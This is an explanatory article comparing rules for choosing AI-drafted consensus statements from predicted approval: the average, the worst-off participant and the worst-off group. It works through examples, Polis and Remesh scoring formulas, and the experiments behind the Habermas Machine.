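# Worst-off participant or worst-off group: whose approval a consensus statement should protect

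## How a consensus statement is chosen from predicted approval

A consensus statement is a text meant to be acceptable to everyone taking part in a deliberation, such as a citizens' assembly, an online consultation or a small group discussion. Human mediators have long written these statements, but since the early 2020s several research teams have built AI systems that do part of this work. A language model drafts candidate statements. The system then uses a second model or a table of votes to estimate how much each participant would approve of each candidate, and applies a fixed rule to those estimates to choose one.

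The rule for choosing a statement matters because participants disagree. One candidate may please most of them and upset a few, while another leaves everyone lukewarm. The obvious rule picks the candidate with the highest average predicted approval. An egalitarian rule picks the candidate with the highest predicted approval from whichever party likes it least. Whoever applies the egalitarian rule must decide whether a party is a single participant or a group, such as the members of one nationality or people who tend to vote alike. The two versions can select different statements from the same predictions.

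### Where the numbers come from

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind put people in the UK into groups of four or five and asked each person to write a short paragraph on a political question, such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads. A 70-billion-parameter language model drafted 16 candidate statements from a prompt containing the question and the group's paragraphs. A reward model, which is trained on people's ratings or choices, then took the question, one participant's paragraph and one candidate, and produced a predicted approval, a single number for how far that participant is expected to agree with that statement. For a group of five, this gave 80 scores. A formula combined each candidate's five scores into one, and the participants then rated the candidate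 with the highest result on a seven-point scale.

The team trained the reward model on data from earlier participants, who had each rated several candidate statements. They turned each person's ratings into pairs of statements and discarded pairs whose ratings differed by a point or less. From the remaining 10,434 pairs, the model learned to predict which statement a person had preferred, given what that person had written. Training language models on human feedback usually involves a single scoring function for all raters. Halpern, Micha and colleagues argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that fitting such a function merges the raters' conflicting judgments and hides how the trade-offs between them are settled. Predicting a separate score for each participant keeps the disagreement visible until the last step, where a designer can change the rule for choosing a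 statement without changing either model.

Predicted approval can be wrong, because the reward model's only information about a participant is the paragraph they wrote. Two people who write the same words get the same scores, however else they differ. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, also warn that language models may predict less accurately for people who communicate most naturally in non-standard English or in another language. They compare this to an election in which some voters receive a confusing ballot.

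Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, instead represent each participant by a language model prompted with, or tuned to, that person's opinion, and score a statement by how probable its wording is under that model. On the online platforms Polis and Remesh, participants write short statements and vote on one another's, so no model has to predict approval from an essay. Because nobody can vote on every statement, Remesh predicts the missing votes with a model that combines the wording of the statements with patterns in the votes already cast, as Hafid, Berriche and Cointet explain in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026). The completed table of votes shows whether each participant agrees or disagrees with each statement, either as observed or as inferred.

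Votes can also be used to select statements before a language model writes any. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a process run on Remesh with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, in which the candidates were the participants' own statements. Scoring rules produced a shortlist, which a language model then distilled into polished collective statements for the participants to vote on a final time. The scoring rule is applied earlier in this process, but the choice of which rule to use is the same.

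### From many scores to one

Bakker and colleagues borrowed their formula from welfare economics, where a social welfare function maps a list of individual utilities to a single number for the group. Write $u_i$ for participant $i$'s predicted approval of a candidate and $n$ for the number of participants. With $p$ as shorthand for $1-\alpha$, the family they use is

$$W_\alpha=\left(\frac{u_1^{p}+u_2^{p}+\dots+u_n^{p}}{n}\right)^{1/p}\quad(\alpha\ge 0,\ \alpha\ne 1),\qquad W_1=\left(u_1u_2\cdots u_n\right)^{1/n}.$$

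The parameter $\alpha$ measures inequality aversion. At $\alpha=0$ the formula is the ordinary mean. At $\alpha=1$ it is the $n$-th root of the product of the scores, which ranks candidates the same way as the product; economists call this Nash or Bernoulli-Nash welfare. As $\alpha$ grows, the lowest scores get more weight, and in the limit $\alpha=\infty$ only the minimum counts.

An example from Halpern and colleagues shows how these settings differ. Suppose one response is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both have a mean of 2, but the first scores higher under the product, where taking the root gives 2 for the first and about 1.73 (the square root of 3 × 1) for the second. It also has the higher minimum, 2 compared with 1.

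All of this treats the scores as cardinal and comparable, so a 0.7 from one participant must mean as much approval as a 0.7 from another. Bakker and colleagues say they assume this for simplicity, but their way of training the reward model gives the assumption little support. The model is trained to fit each person's own comparisons between pairs of statements. Adding a constant to all of a person's scores would leave those comparisons unchanged, so the ratings don't determine how high or low that person's scores should be overall.

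Adding a constant to all of one participant's scores can change which statement has the highest minimum score, but not which has the highest average. Suppose one participant scores statements X and Y at 0.6 and 0.5, and another scores them at 0.4 and 0.7. The lowest score is 0.4 for X and 0.5 for Y, so a rule that maximises the minimum picks Y. If the second participant's scores both rise by 0.3, to 0.7 and 1.0, the lowest scores become 0.6 for X and 0.5 for Y, and the rule picks X, even though each participant still prefers the same statement as before. The average favours Y both times. Protecting the least satisfied participant therefore requires score levels to be comparable across participants, which averaging does not. Blair and Larson note that a rule based on the product of the scores also requires that none of them be negative.

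DeepMind's later system, the Habermas Machine, avoids the problem by ignoring the size of the scores. It converts each participant's predicted approval into a ranking of the candidates and counts the rankings as ballots, using the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes two layers of voting. Each simulated election picks one winner from 16 drafts. Four such winners go to the real participants, whose own rankings decide among them. Tessler and colleagues defend rankings by arguing that weighing the strength of one person's preference against another's is questionable and may invite people to exaggerate. Chooi and colleagues object that the rule is majoritarian, because even a slight majority can override a minority that feels strongly.

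### Three rules

The utilitarian rule chooses the statement with the highest average approval across participants. With $u_i(s)$ for participant $i$'s approval of statement $s$, it maximises $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i(s)$, which is $W_0$. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses this rule. A mediator model drafts a slate of statements from lawmakers' positions, agents rate how well each statement represents them, and the statement with the highest mean rating wins. The cycle then repeats with the agents' feedback, for five rounds. Hafid and colleagues, who compare ways of picking a small set of opinions from Remesh data, include a score that counts the users who approve an opinion. When every vote is a yes or a no, this count ranks opinions in the same order as average approval.

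The worst-off-participant rule chooses the statement $s$ that maximises $\min_i u_i(s)$, the lowest approval from any single participant. It is the extreme case of the same family of rules. Blair and Larson adopt it for cases where a system must return one text, reasoning that a consensus statement should be agreeable to all parties. If two statements tie on the lowest score, a refinement called leximin compares the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on.

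The worst-off-group rule needs one more ingredient, a partition: a division of the participants into groups so that each person is in exactly one. It averages approval inside each group, takes the lowest of those averages, and chooses the statement for which that figure is highest. Konya and colleagues call the voting version max-min agreement. If $a(s,G)$ is the proportion of group $G$ that agrees with statement $s$, they rank statements by

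$$a_{\min}(s,\mathcal{G})=\min\{a(s,G)\mid G\in\mathcal{G}\},$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of groups. With only two groups this is the smaller of two percentages, which is how *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) scores statements from Polis. The groups have different origins on the two platforms: Remesh works with groups defined in advance, while Polis learns them from the votes, a contrast drawn in *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025).

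The result of the worst-off-group rule depends on how participants are divided into groups. The rule is the same as the utilitarian rule if everyone is in one group, and the same as the worst-off-participant rule if each participant is a separate group. It averages predicted approval within each group, so high approval from some members can mask low approval from another. Group size has no effect, so a group of ten people can count for as much as a group of sixty.

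Here, "worst-off" means least approving of the statement, regardless of poverty, disadvantage or bad treatment outside the deliberation. A wealthy participant who detests the text can therefore be the worst off. The term comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who argued for arrangements that make the worst-off member of a group as well off as possible, so many papers call the minimum rule Rawlsian. The rule as used here compares only approval of the statement, which is much narrower than a person's condition in life.

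### A worked example

Imagine 100 participants in three groups: A with 60 members, B with 30 and C with 10. Five members of A hold a different view from the rest of their group. The system has three candidate statements, and approval of each is scored from 0 (complete rejection) to 1 (complete agreement).

| | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, most members (55) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Group A, the five | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
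| Group B (30) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Group C (10) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average of all 100 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Lowest group average | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Lowest single score | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The utilitarian rule picks S1. Its average predicted approval is (60 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.3) / 100 = 0.72, compared with 0.66 for S2 and 0.40 for S3. Group A is large and strongly approves of S1, which outweighs the lower approval in B and C.

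The worst-off-group rule picks S2 because its lowest group average is higher than that of S1 or S3. For S2, group A's average is (55 × 0.7 + 5 × 0.1) / 60 = 0.65, B's is 0.7 and C's is 0.6, so the lowest is 0.6. The lowest average is 0.3 for S1, from group C, and 0.4 for S3. The five dissenters in A have a predicted approval of 0.1 for S2, but they lower A's average only from 0.7 to 0.65, which is still above C's.

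The worst-off-participant rule selects S3 because its lowest predicted approval is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for S1 (among the members of C) and 0.1 for S2 (among the five). Moving from S2 to S3 raises approval by 0.3 for each of the five, but lowers it by 0.3 for each of 85 people and by 0.2 for each of the ten members of C, so 95 of the 100 participants would prefer S2.

In the example, the worst-off-group rule selects S2, but only once someone has divided the hundred participants into A, B and C. When the welfare family is applied to the 100 individual scores, S2 does not win at any value of $\alpha$. S1 still leads at $\alpha=1$, the product, with 0.68 against 0.63 for S2 and 0.40 for S3, and it stays ahead until $\alpha$ reaches about 8.8, where S3 overtakes it. S1 also wins a ranked vote, beating S2 by 60 to 40 and S3 by 90 to 10. The worst-off-group rule is therefore not a moderate compromise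 between the average and the minimum in this example.

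## Choosing for the least satisfied participant

The worst-off-participant rule suits a consensus statement because a text meant to be acceptable to everyone should be checked against the person most likely to reject it. The rule doesn't require dividing participants into groups, so nobody has to decide which traits or voting patterns make a group. It also considers each person's approval separately, so no one's dissent is lost in an average, as happened to the five dissenters in group A in the example of 100 participants.

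Protecting those five meant choosing a statement that the other 95 liked less. How often a real system would make that trade-off depends on how well it can identify who is least satisfied and on how many people take part.

### An early test with human raters

Bakker and colleagues compared three ways of combining predicted approval: the average, the product and the minimum. They kept the drafting model and the reward model the same. Group members then rated the selected statements, and the team calculated the same three measures from the actual ratings. If the choice of formula mattered, the statements each formula selected should have scored highest on that formula's measure.

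Only one of the nine comparisons (three pairs of formulas on three measures) had a 95% confidence interval that excluded chance. In that comparison, statements selected by the utilitarian rule had a higher minimum rating than statements selected for their minimum, the opposite of what we would expect. This result deserves little weight, because if the formulas were equivalent and the comparisons independent, at least one of the nine intervals would exclude chance about 37% of the time.

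Bakker and colleagues think that selecting by the average already raises the lowest ratings, so the formulas have much the same effect. Their main experiment supports this. Utilitarian selection led to higher average and minimum ratings within the group than the same language model without a selection step. On questions that divided a group, it produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with in 40.8% of rounds, compared with 31.9% without selection.

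In one example, the question was whether to ban smoking in the home. Without selection, the model proposed a ban where children are present, and the four participants rated this 4, 6, 2 and 4 out of 7. The utilitarian choice, which proposed a ban in public places but not in the home, got 5, 7, 3 and 7. The average rose from 4 to 5.5 and the minimum from 2 to 3.

Small groups make this overlap likely, since the lowest score in a group of five counts for a fifth of the average. The 16 drafts also come from one model answering one prompt, so they may differ too little for the formula to matter. Leaving an opinion out of the prompt had a clearer effect. When the team silently did this, agreement was 0.47 points lower among excluded participants than among included ones. Tessler and colleagues report that the later Habermas Machine, which has no minimum rule, gave minority views more than proportional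 weight after participants criticised a first draft.

*Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026) describes a related experiment in which people rated recommendations made for a group. Satisfaction and perceived consensus did differ significantly between aggregation strategies. Letting a language model pick the strategy for each group gave the highest average scores for fairness (0.82) and consensus (0.81) on a scale from −3 to 3. Items to recommend probably differ from one another more than 16 drafts of the same paragraph do.

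### What choices between statements leave open

The reward model's training suggests another possible reason for the null result. This explanation is an inference from Bakker and colleagues' training method. They do not propose it, and their experiment does not test it.

The model learned only from pairs of statements that the same person had rated. The standard model for such data, the Bradley-Terry model, ties each choice to the difference between two rewards, as *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) explains. With $u_i(s)$ for participant $i$'s score for statement $s$, the predicted probability that $i$ prefers $s$ to $t$ is

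$$P_i(s\succ t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i(s)-u_i(t))}}.$$

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses a more general curve, but the probability again depends only on a difference between scores. Adding a constant $c_i$ to all of participant $i$'s scores therefore leaves the probability unchanged, so the training data cannot determine $c_i$. The trained model still outputs some overall level for each person's scores, but that level comes from the model's starting weights and the course of training, so it is not evidence of how satisfied the person is.

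The constants add the same amount, $\sum_i c_i$, to every statement's total, so the utilitarian winner stays the same, but they can change which statement has the highest minimum, and far more freely than the earlier two-person example showed.

Pick any statement $s^*$ and set $c_i=-u_i(s^*)$. Everyone's score for $s^*$ is now 0, so its minimum is 0. For any other statement $t$ the minimum is

$$\min_i\,[u_i(t)-u_i(s^*)],$$

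which is negative as soon as one participant prefers $s^*$ to $t$. Some choice of constants therefore makes $s^*$ a winner whenever it is Pareto optimal in the strong sense that Boehmer and Dierking (2026), in *Single-Winner Voting on Matchings*, define: no rival is better for someone and worse for nobody. All three statements in the 100-participant example meet this condition. The same pairwise choices are compatible with a win for S1, S2 or S3 under the worst-off-participant rule.

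One fix, proposed in *On relative egalitarianism*, is to rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then apply leximin. This removes the constants, but it assumes that everyone's least favourite option is equally bad for them. For example, a participant who would happily sign any of the 16 drafts is still assigned a utility of 0 for their least favourite.

With many participants, each candidate is likely to be somebody's last choice, in which case every candidate's minimum score is 0. In the example, 10 people like S1 least, 5 like S2 least and 85 like S3 least, so the candidates tie. Leximin then selects S2, which has the fewest zeros, and ranks S3 last, although S3 won on the raw scores.

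Armstrong and Mattei (2026) arrive at a similar count in *Optimal Voting* by asking which voting rule does best, on average, for the least satisfied voter when the system has only rankings. If there are many voters and their utilities are independent, the best rule is the veto rule, which picks the option that the fewest people rank last. A system that relies on rankings, as the Habermas Machine does, could use the veto rule to apply the worst-off-participant rule. Armstrong and Mattei concede that independence between voters is far from realistic.

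The other fix is to train on people's absolute ratings. But some people rate everything higher or lower than others do, and *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) gives this as a reason to prefer comparisons. The designer has to choose between ratings, which measure each person's level of approval unreliably, and comparisons, which don't measure it at all.

### Writing a statement with the minimum in view

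Bakker and colleagues' system applies the formula only after the drafts are written. If all 16 drafts upset the same person, the formula can do little for that person. Blair and Larson apply the minimum during the writing.

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Blair and Larson score a text for each participant by adding up the log probabilities that the participant's model gives to the tokens so far, so even an unfinished text has a score for every participant. There are too many possible texts to check them all for the one whose lowest score is highest, so Blair and Larson use two approximate searches.

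*Finite lookahead* tries every continuation up to four tokens long, with two options at each step. It scores the text so far plus each continuation by how well it satisfies the least satisfied participant, keeps only the first token of the best continuation, and repeats. Looking ahead matters because a search that judges one token at a time tends to choose vague words. *Beam search* extends the four best partial statements at each step and keeps the best four of the results. In both methods, a language model tidies the finished text.

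To compare methods, they define egalitarian perplexity. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model: a value of 3 means that the model was, on average, as unsure of each token as if it were choosing among three equally likely ones. For a statement $X$ of $L$ tokens $a_1,\dots,a_L$, with $\pi_i$ for the model prompted with participant $i$'s opinion,

$$\mathrm{EPPL}(X)=\max_i\ \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log \pi_i(a_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})\Big).$$

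This is the perplexity for whichever participant's model finds the text most surprising, so lower is better.

The main test used three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, including whether we are living in a golden age of democracy. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, both wrote and scored the statements. Baselines included the best of four ordinary drafts and a version of the Habermas Machine's procedure run by prompting the same model. In further tests on five questions, another small model, Gemma 2 9B, wrote the statements. Gemma and Llama scored them, and GPT-4.1 ranked six methods on behalf of each participant. The last column below gives each method's worst rank from any participant, averaged over runs.

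| Method | Llama writes and scores | Gemma writes and scores | Gemma writes, Llama scores | Worst rank from GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Finite lookahead | 4.18 | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Best of 4 drafts | 6.35 | – | – | – |
| Best of 5 drafts | – | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Best of 50 drafts | – | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine | 9.67 | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

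Beam search has a large lead in the first column, but that column measures the quantity the search optimises, as scored by the model that wrote the text. When a different model does the scoring, the best of five ordinary drafts does better than either search. In the further tests, the best of 50 drafts comes first on all three measures, and that method is the worst-off-participant rule applied to more candidates. Widening the beam from four partial statements to eight worsened Gemma's score from 7.84 to 12.56. Blair and Larson think this is probably because the search discards promising openings too early.

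All of these scores come from models, since no participants rated the generated statements. Blair and Larson checked their scoring method against 42 people's ratings of five statements on abortion. The model's probabilities tracked a person's ratings better when it received more of that person's written opinion, but Blair and Larson describe the correlation as somewhat low even with the full opinion. A probability can also be low for reasons unrelated to approval. For example, a participant who writes in an unusual style may look like the least satisfied whatever the statement proposes.

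They also ran the methods once on the views of 41 people about Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the county around it. Beam search scored 3.29, the best of four drafts 6.17 and the prompted Habermas Machine 14.08. The beam-search statement asked for affordable housing, public transport, mental health services, better roads and an inclusive community. The Habermas statement included more contentious details, such as traffic cameras, renters' rights and support for refugees. One run is weak evidence, but it makes sense that a statement would stay general if it must not surprise any of 41 people.

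### Large groups and yes-or-no votes

As more people take part in a deliberation, it becomes harder to find a statement that nobody firmly opposes. Suppose each participant has an independent 1% chance of rejecting a given statement. A group of five contains at least one such person about 5% of the time, a group of 100 about 63% of the time, and a group of 1,000 almost always. In very large groups, every candidate statement therefore has roughly the same minimum approval.

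In approval models such as those Boehmer and Dierking study, approval counts as 1 and disapproval as 0, so a statement's minimum score is 1 only when everyone approves. If every statement has at least one dissenter, every minimum is 0 and the worst-off-participant rule cannot choose between the statements.

Leximin is the usual way to break such ties, but with approve-or-reject votes it only counts approvers. It lists each statement's votes from lowest to highest and chooses the statement with the higher vote at the first position where the lists differ. If $a$ of $n$ participants approve a statement, its list has $n-a$ zeros followed by $a$ ones. A statement with fewer approvers has more zeros, so its list still has a 0 where the first list turns to 1, and leximin ranks it lower. Leximin therefore always gives the same ranking as the utilitarian rule. A statement that 51 people approve and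 49 reject beats one that 50 approve and 50 reject, regardless of who objects.

Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong (2003), in *Collective Choice under Dichotomous Preferences*, find that the rule of picking whatever the most people approve is efficient and strategy-proof (nobody gains by misreporting what they like). Moulin (2024), in *Fair Mixing and participatory democracy*, nevertheless considers the rule fatally flawed because it ignores minorities entirely, as leximin also does on yes-or-no votes.

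The collapse happens because the system must pick a single text. If it can instead hold a lottery between outcomes, or give each one a share of the time, a participant's utility is the probability or share of time given to outcomes they like, which can be anything from 0 to 1. In a five-person example of Moulin's, three people like one outcome and two like another. Counting approvals picks the first outcome every time. Leximin splits the probability equally between the two, so everyone gets an outcome they like half the time.

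When a rule chooses for the least satisfied participant, group size stops mattering. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) point out in *Fair mixing* that the egalitarian lottery treats any number of people with identical preferences as one person. Decisions on several issues lead to a similar result. *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (2023) gives an example with four issues and blocs of 66, 33 and 1 voters. The utilitarian rule gives the largest bloc its way on all four issues, while leximin gives it two and the other blocs one each, so the single voter gets as much as the bloc of 33. A consensus statement made up of separate clauses could have the same problem.

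When a lottery over statements is possible, Blair and Larson instead maximise the product of participants' expected utilities. This gives groups a guarantee in proportion to their size. No coalition could assign its proportional share of the probability to statements of its own choosing and make one member better off without making another worse off.

### One person's power over the result

Graded scores avoid the collapse, but they give much power to whoever scores lowest. Suppose four of five participants score statement X at 0.9 and Y at 0.5, while the fifth scores X at 0.6 and Y at 0.7. The minimum is 0.6 for X and 0.5 for Y, so X wins. If the fifth participant falsely reports 0.1 for X, Y wins. Under the utilitarian rule, the same lie lowers X's average from 0.84 to 0.74, still far above Y's 0.54. When a reward model predicts approval from a written opinion, a participant can try to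 exaggerate their disapproval by writing a more extreme paragraph.

Aziz and colleagues show that people can also gain by lying under the egalitarian lottery. In one example, the first of three people likes outcomes *a* and *b*, the second likes only *b* and the third likes only *c*. With honest reports, *b* and *c* each get half the probability, so everyone has a utility of one half. If the first person claims to like only *a*, each outcome gets a third of the probability. The first person, who still likes *b*, then gets a liked outcome two-thirds of the time. Aziz and colleagues prove that nobody gains from such lies if the organiser can exclude people from outcomes they say they dislike, as with a club meeting or a cable channel. That remedy doesn't work for a consensus statement, because it is made on behalf of its critics too.

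Honest mistakes have a similar effect. Bakker and colleagues had participants rate every statement twice and dropped people whose two sets of ratings agreed too weakly. In the evaluation data, they kept 1,164 of 1,687 people, or 69%. At that rate, about 84% of randomly formed groups of five would include at least one unreliable rater.

The reward model also makes errors, which matter more for a minimum than for an average. Suppose everyone in a group truly approves of a statement equally and the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed. With five people, the lowest predicted score varies by chance about 1.5 times as much as the average score. With 100 people, it varies more than four times as much, because errors partly cancel in the average, while the lowest score comes from the person whose approval the model underestimates most.

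### Softer versions of the minimum

One way to soften the rule is to use a large but finite $\alpha$ in the welfare family that Bakker and colleagues borrowed. Armstrong and Mattei calculate that, in a system that uses only rankings, strongly egalitarian settings give an option nearly full points for any position in a voter's ranking except the last few, where the points drop sharply. When the formula uses scores instead, one hostile participant can still veto a statement at any $\alpha$ of 1 or more, because a single score of 0 brings the whole result to 0.

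Averaging the approval scores of the least satisfied participants limits how much any one person can lower a statement's result. For each statement, the method averages the lowest 20% of scores, for example, and then selects the statement with the highest average. In risk management, this calculation is called expected shortfall. With 100 participants, a 20% tail and scores from 0 to 1, one person can lower a statement's result by at most 0.05, because each score makes up a twentieth of the average.

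In the 100-participant example, the size of the tail decides the outcome:

| Share of participants averaged | S1 | S2 | S3 | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 5% | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | S3 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | S3 |
| Lowest 20% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | S2 |
| Everyone | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.40 | S1 |

S2 wins when the tail is anywhere from 13% to 69% of participants. No value of $\alpha$ could select S2 without dividing participants into groups. Tail averaging can, although someone still has to choose the percentage.

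Two of the earlier problems remain. Who is in the tail depends on the participants' undetermined constants, so levels of approval still have to be comparable between participants. With yes-or-no votes, the tail average is 0 when everyone in the tail votes no and otherwise rises with the number of approvers, so it never ranks a statement above another that more people approve.

A blunter option is to discard the lowest few scores and take the minimum of the rest. If the system ignores the five lowest scores for each statement, S2 wins with 0.6, against 0.3 for S1 and 0.4 for S3, and up to five mistaken or dishonest zeros do no harm. But the five scores it discards for S2 come from the dissenters in group A. The system cannot tell from the scores alone whether a low score is sincere, mistaken or strategic, so each extra score it discards as possible noise can leave another real objector unprotected.

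## Choosing for the least satisfied group

Averaging approval within each group before taking the minimum across groups eases several problems of the worst-off-participant rule. One hostile member of a group of 30 can lower the group's average by at most a thirtieth of the scale. With yes-or-no votes, statements are less likely to tie, because the share of a group that approves can take many values between 0 and 1. Because participants vote directly on whether they accept a text, the result also doesn't depend on the arbitrary score levels of a reward model trained on comparisons. Some people may still click "agree" more readily than others.

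Choosing for the least satisfied group requires someone to define the groups, and a group's average approval can be high even when some members strongly object. How much this matters depends on the formula that combines the groups' approval and on how finely the organisers divide the participants.

### Two scores

Remesh scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group, while Polis multiplies the rates. If $A_g(s)$ members of group $g$ agree with statement $s$ and $V_g(s)$ members have voted on it, the Polis score, which Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) set out in *Polis*, is

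$$\mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\frac{A_g(s)+1}{V_g(s)+2}.$$

GAC stands for group-aware consensus. The added 1 and 2 smooth the approval rates, so a group with no votes gets a rate of one half, and a few votes move the rate only part of the way from there to the observed share. Three votes in favour and none against give 0.8, while 300 in favour and none against give more than 0.99. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a page from the nonprofit behind Polis, presents the score as a counter to the tyranny of the majority, because one small group united against a statement can keep the statement's score low even if every other group unanimously supports it.

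In the earlier example with groups A, B and C, both formulas select S2. Its lowest group average is 0.6, and its product (without the smoothing, which applies to votes) is 0.65 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.27, against 0.14 for S1 and 0.06 for S3. But the formulas can disagree, because multiplying the rates lets high approval in one group make up for low approval in another. A statement with approval rates of 95%, 95% and 50% has a product of 0.45, slightly more than the 0.42 for a statement with 75% in every group. The minimum favors the second statement, because its lowest rate is 75% rather than 50%.

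*The Structure of Bridging*, by Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, shows that the formulas also differ on what counts as evenly spread support. In its example, 100 voters are split into groups of 70 and 30, and 60 of the 100 voters approve a statement.

| Approvers in the group of 70 | Approvers in the group of 30 | Approval rates | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 18 | 60% and 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
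| 30 | 30 | 43% and 100% | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The minimum is highest when both groups approve at the same rate, because moving an approval from one group to the other then lowers one of the rates. If $x$ and $y$ are the numbers of approvers in the two groups, the unsmoothed product score is $xy/(70\times 30)$. The group sizes are fixed, so only $xy$ matters, and with $x+y=60$ it is largest at $x=y=30$. Blair and colleagues describe the product as counting connections, or pairs of approvers from different groups.

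In the second row, 40 of the 70 members of the larger group reject the statement. The product can also rank a less popular statement first. With groups of 90 and 10, a statement approved by 35 people in the large group and all 10 in the small one has a Polis score of 0.359. Another, approved by 54 and 6, scores 0.349, although 60 people approve it, compared with 45 for the first. The minimum would select the more popular statement, because its lowest group approval rate is 0.60, against 0.39 for the other.

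Redrawing the groups can also move the two scores in opposite directions. If each group still has 30 approvers but both groups now have 50 members, the product falls from 0.43 to 0.36 while the minimum rises from 0.43 to 0.60, even though nobody has changed a vote. The 40 people who disapprove are now split between the two groups instead of all being in one. As Blair and colleagues note, theorists disagree about whether opposition should weigh more when it comes from one united group or from many different kinds of people.

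Such conflicts may be uncommon in practice. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* reports that, in data from four Polis conversations, the minimum closely tracked the product, even though one opinion group was often much larger than the other.

Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, call max-min agreement a counterpart of the Rawlsian welfare function that "treats population groups as individuals". They also acknowledge that the least agreeable group fully determines the score, and they offer a more flexible formula. Write $a_g$ for group $g$'s approval rate, $a_{\min}$ for the lowest of these rates and $w_g$ for the group's share of the population. The score is then a weighted average of the $a_g$, in which each group's weight is proportional to

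$$e^{\lambda(a_{\min}-a_g)}\,w_g^{\beta}.$$

Raising $\lambda$ shifts weight towards the groups that approve least, and $\beta$ sets how much a group's size counts. The score is overall approval when $\lambda=0$ and $\beta=1$, and it becomes the lowest approval of any group as $\lambda$ grows without limit.

In the example of 100 participants, S2 scores higher than S1 once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.1 if groups are weighted by size. If all groups count equally ($\beta=0$), S2 scores higher even at $\lambda=0$, which gives no extra priority to the least satisfied group. S2 then averages 0.65 across the three groups, compared with 0.57 for S1.

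### Splitting a group

A fact about averages shows how the worst-off-group rule behaves between its two extremes, a single group of everyone and a separate group for each person. Suppose the organisers split group $G$ into two parts, $H$ with $h$ members and $K$ with $k$ members. With $a(s,G)$ as the group's average approval of statement $s$,

$$a(s,G)=\frac{h\,a(s,H)+k\,a(s,K)}{h+k}.$$

This value lies between $a(s,H)$ and $a(s,K)$, so at least one of the parts approves of the statement no more than $G$ did. The lowest group average therefore falls or stays the same. Repeating the split until everybody is alone gives, for every statement,

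$$\text{overall average}\ \ge\ \text{lowest group average}\ \ge\ \text{lowest single score}.$$

The same is true of the unsmoothed product, because the product of two rates that are at most 1 is no higher than the smaller rate.

If the groups cover everyone, overall approval can't be lower than the lowest group's rate. For example, if every group approves at 84% or more, overall approval is also at least 84%. For the same reason, organisers can make a statement look more widely accepted by reporting fewer groups.

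Splitting a group never raises a statement's score, but it lowers some scores more than others, so the selected statement can change. The table shows different ways to divide the same 100 people, who include the five dissenters in group A.

| Groups | S1 | S2 | S3 | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.40 | S1 |
| A, B and C | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 | S2 |
| A without the five, B, and C with the five | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.40 | S1 |
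| A without the five, the five, B and C | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | S3 |
| Each person alone | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | S3 |

Giving the five a group of their own protects them as fully as the worst-off-participant rule would. If they are moved into C instead, their liking for S1 and dislike of S2 raise C's average for S1 from 0.3 to 0.5 and lower its average for S2 from 0.6 to 0.43. The rule then selects S1, the statement that C's ten original members like least. A small group can therefore lose its protection when the organisers add people with different views to it.

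### Nineteen segments and three sides

Two projects on Remesh show what the number of groups means in practice. In 2023, Konya and colleagues used max-min agreement to write guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, wars and conflicts, and vaccine information, as part of an OpenAI programme on democratic input to AI. For each topic, 250 or 300 people in the US answered open questions and voted on one another's answers, and a model estimated the missing votes. The team took the answers with the highest minimum agreement across demographic segments. The language model GPT-4 then summarised these answers and turned them into policy clauses.

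The system ranked the clauses by how well the public's answers justified them. For each clause, it found the answer that best supported it, rated that support from 0 to 1, and multiplied the rating by the answer's max-min agreement. In one example, a support rating of 0.8 and a max-min agreement of 0.6 gave a score of 0.48. Facilitators typically chose 7 to 15 of the 30 to 40 clauses. Experts then suggested revisions, a second group of participants gave feedback, and the team recruited another 1,000 people per topic to vote on the finished guidelines.

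| Guidelines | Overall support | Lowest support | Segments with the lowest support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 70% | Women; non-religious people; Black people; people with a high-school education or less |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 75% | Religious people who are not Christian |
| Vaccine information | 78% | 72% | Republicans |

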